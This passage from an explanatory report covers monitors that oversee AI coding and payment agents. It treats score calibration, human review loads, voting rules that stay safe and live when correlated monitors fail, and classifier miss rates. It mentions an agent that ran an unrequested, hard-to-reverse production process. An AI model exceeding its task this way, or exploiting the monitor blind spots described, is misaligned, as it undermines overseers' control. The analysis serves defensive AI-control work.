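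Asking a person at the first flag prevents the agent from making the repeated attempts that auto mode allows, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a rule that stopped at the first flag would interrupt 87% of tasks with 500 harmless actions. OpenAI's rate may be different, but the company accepts that its checks will sometimes slow, pause or end harmless work, including long-running jobs.

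### Calibrating monitors

Many monitors give a score instead of a yes or no, and two monitors that notice the same things can still give different scores because one is stricter. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the British AI safety organisation Apollo Research, measured how large such differences are. Apollo inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions into records of real coding sessions. Sixteen models then scored 2,904 of these records for severity, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm).

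Apollo describes two cases in detail. In one, the user asked an agent only to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent also ran a full production process and made changes that were hard to reverse. In the other, an agent saved a website token in a file after correctly noting that such tokens are publicly visible anyway. The table compares some of the models' scores with Apollo's reference score.

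| Monitor | Unrequested production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If a score of 7 triggers a review, three of the six models flag the production run. Opus 4.8 also recognised a serious failure but scored it lower because the damage was recoverable. Across the whole test, Claude models tended to give lower scores and Gemini 2.5 Flash high ones.

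Differences in strictness alone can produce many disagreements. Suppose two monitors rank a million harmless actions in the same order, but one scores every action two points higher. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with an average of 2 for the lenient monitor and 4 for the strict one. If a score of 6 counts as a flag, the strict monitor flags about 22,750 actions and the lenient one about 32. They disagree on about 22,700 actions, although neither has detected anything that the other missed.

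A developer can remove these disagreements by giving each monitor its own threshold, set so that each flags the same share of ordinary actions. For a 1% share, the thresholds in this example would be about 4.3 and 6.3, and the two monitors would flag exactly the same actions. If enough labelled cases are available, a better method is to measure how often actions with a given score turn out to be harmful. The developer can then convert each monitor's score into a probability of harm and weigh those probabilities against the downsides of caution.

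Calibration corrects a monitor's overall strictness but not its misjudgements of particular cases. GPT-5.5 gave both of Apollo's examples a 7, so no adjustment of its scale could separate them. Opus 4.8 ranked them in the right order, so a lower threshold would let it flag only the first.

Averaging scores from different companies' models helped more than running one model several times, which leaves that model's bias in place. The best single monitor's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, and the best group of three, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, reached 0.92. The gain is probably a little smaller in practice, because Apollo chose and measured the best groups on the same data. The group cost $0.89 per session, while two cheap models together cost about $0.04 and often did better than one expensive model. Averaging is a form of fusion and hides disagreement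 between the monitors, so a developer who also wants to use disagreement as a warning has to keep the separate scores.

Models from the same company are a weaker check on each other, as the research on language-model judges would suggest. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the reference scores. The errors of some pairs of Claude models had a correlation of 0.78, so two such monitors are worth only about 1.1 independent ones.

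Apollo's reference scores also came from language models, though these models had more information and the scores went through several rounds of review. Apollo's staff agreed with 99 of the 100 scores they checked by hand. The scores may still favour monitors that share those models' biases.

### How many cases people would have to review

Calibrated monitors still raise false alarms, and a busy system multiplies them. Suppose a company's agents take a million harmless actions a day, and three independent monitors each wrongly flag 1% of them. At least one monitor flags

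1 − 0.99³ ≈ 2.97%

of the actions. In nearly all of these cases the monitors disagree, so people who review every disagreement have about 29,700 cases a day. Requiring at least two flags reduces the number to

(3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³) × 1,000,000 ≈ 298.

The stricter requirement also misses more. If each monitor misses 20% of harmful actions, all three miss 0.2³ = 0.8% of them, while at least two miss

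3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

The table also shows how many reviewers are needed if each review takes two minutes and each reviewer works six hours a day. The last column is based on 100 harmful actions a day, in addition to the million harmless ones.

| Flags needed for a review | False alarms per day | Reviewers needed for them | Harmful actions missed | Harmful actions caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
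| One | 29,701 | 165 | 0.8% | 99.2 |
| Two | 298 | 2 | 10.4% | 89.6 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 48.8% | 51.2 |

Reviewing cases with only one flag catches 9.6 more harmful actions a day but adds about 29,400 false alarms. That is roughly 3,100 reviews, or 100 hours of work, for each extra catch. That much work may be justified for an agent that can delete customers' data, but not for one that can only overwrite temporary files.

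The extra reviews help even less if the monitors share a blind spot. Suppose all three miss the same 5% of harmful actions, and each monitor's total miss rate stays at 20%. The one-flag rule then misses 5.4% and the two-flag rule 11.4%, so the extra reviews catch only six more harmful actions a day. These figures also assume that reviewers make no mistakes, which is unlikely if they have to read hundreds of false alarms for each real one. A sudden surge can also overload them, as it did Waymo's remote staff.

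A stronger monitor can first check the cases with one flag, so that people review only the ones it doesn't clear, along with every case that has two or three flags. If it performed like the second stage of auto mode, it would clear about 95% of the false alarms it checked and wrongly clear about 11% of the harmful actions. People would then review about 1,700 false alarms a day instead of 29,700, and the system would miss about 1.9% of all harmful actions. This seems the best of these options for most companies, provided the stronger monitor does as well on disputed cases as auto mode's second stage did in Anthropic's tests.

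OpenAI's reviewers seem to have had a much lighter load in the first months of monitoring. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the company's monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions, or roughly seven a day, produced alerts that needed human review, and none reached the highest severity. Many of those alerts came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. So few alerts are easy to review carefully, but it's unclear from the number alone whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed a lot.

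### Safe rules and live rules

Error rates describe how a rule performs on average, but a company may also want a rule that still works when particular monitors fail together. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) applies two concepts from distributed computing, the study of systems made up of many cooperating machines. A rule is safe if it never lets a bad action run, and live if it never blocks a good one. It is easy to meet one of these conditions by blocking or allowing everything, but hard to meet both whichever of the expected failures occurs.

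An agent that pays invoices might have nine monitors checking each payment. The monitors use models from three families, each built on a different base model. Within each family, one monitor reads the invoice, one reads the company's own record of the supplier, and one reads the supplier's website. If one family and one source are bad at the same time, every monitor that belongs to that family or reads that source may give the wrong answer.

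| | Invoice | Company record | Supplier's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Family B | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Family C | Wrong | Right | Right |

Here family A and the invoice are bad, which corrupts five of the nine votes. A majority vote would therefore approve a bad payment.

Changing the number of votes needed does not solve the problem. A safe rule must require at least six approvals, because corrupted monitors can supply five. But only four sound monitors remain to approve a good payment, so the rule can require no more than four if it is to be live.

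Giving some monitors more weight doesn't help either. There are nine possible combinations of one bad family and one bad source, and each monitor belongs to five of them. The average combination holds five-ninths of the total weight, so some combination holds at least that much. A safe rule therefore has to require more than five-ninths of the weight to approve a payment. But when that combination is bad, the sound monitors hold at most four-ninths, which isn't enough to approve a good payment.

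A rule that considers which monitors approve can succeed where counting fails. It approves a payment only if, for any one family and any one source, at least one approving monitor neither belongs to that family nor reads that source. In the table, the five corrupted monitors all belong to family A or read the invoice, so they cannot get a payment approved by themselves, and the rule is safe. The four sound monitors come from two families and read two sources. Any one family and one source include at most three of them, so their four approvals are enough, and the rule is live.

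Under this rule, three approvals can be enough if they come from three different families and three different sources, but the five corrupted approvals in the table are not enough. The rule can be both safe and live only with at least three families and three sources. With only two families, for example, if one is bad, the sound monitors all belong to the other, and a single bad family could account for all their approvals.

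The guarantee depends on the assumption about what can fail together. If two families and one source failed at once, they would corrupt seven votes, and the rule could approve a bad payment. Models from different companies share many errors, so buying from three suppliers does not by itself justify the assumption.

### Counting sources instead of votes

A simpler rule is possible if bad approvals can come only from a bad source, and only one source is bad at a time. The rule approves a payment when the monitors in favour have read at least two different sources between them, however many vote against it. In Zanolini's tests on payment approvals, this rule was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%.

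This rule suits payments because a monitor can check an account number against several records. There are usually fewer records for checking a coding agent's actions. Both stages of auto mode's classifier read the same messages and commands, so they count as one source even when they agree.

Anthropic has since given the classifier information that does not depend on what the user or the agent wrote, such as whether the destination of uploaded code is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. In a pilot with Apollo Research, changes that mainly added such information reduced the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

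More context can show what a command would do, but often not whether the user wanted it. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the project's records can show that the agent's command would delete shared copies as well as local ones, but only the user can say whether they meant both.
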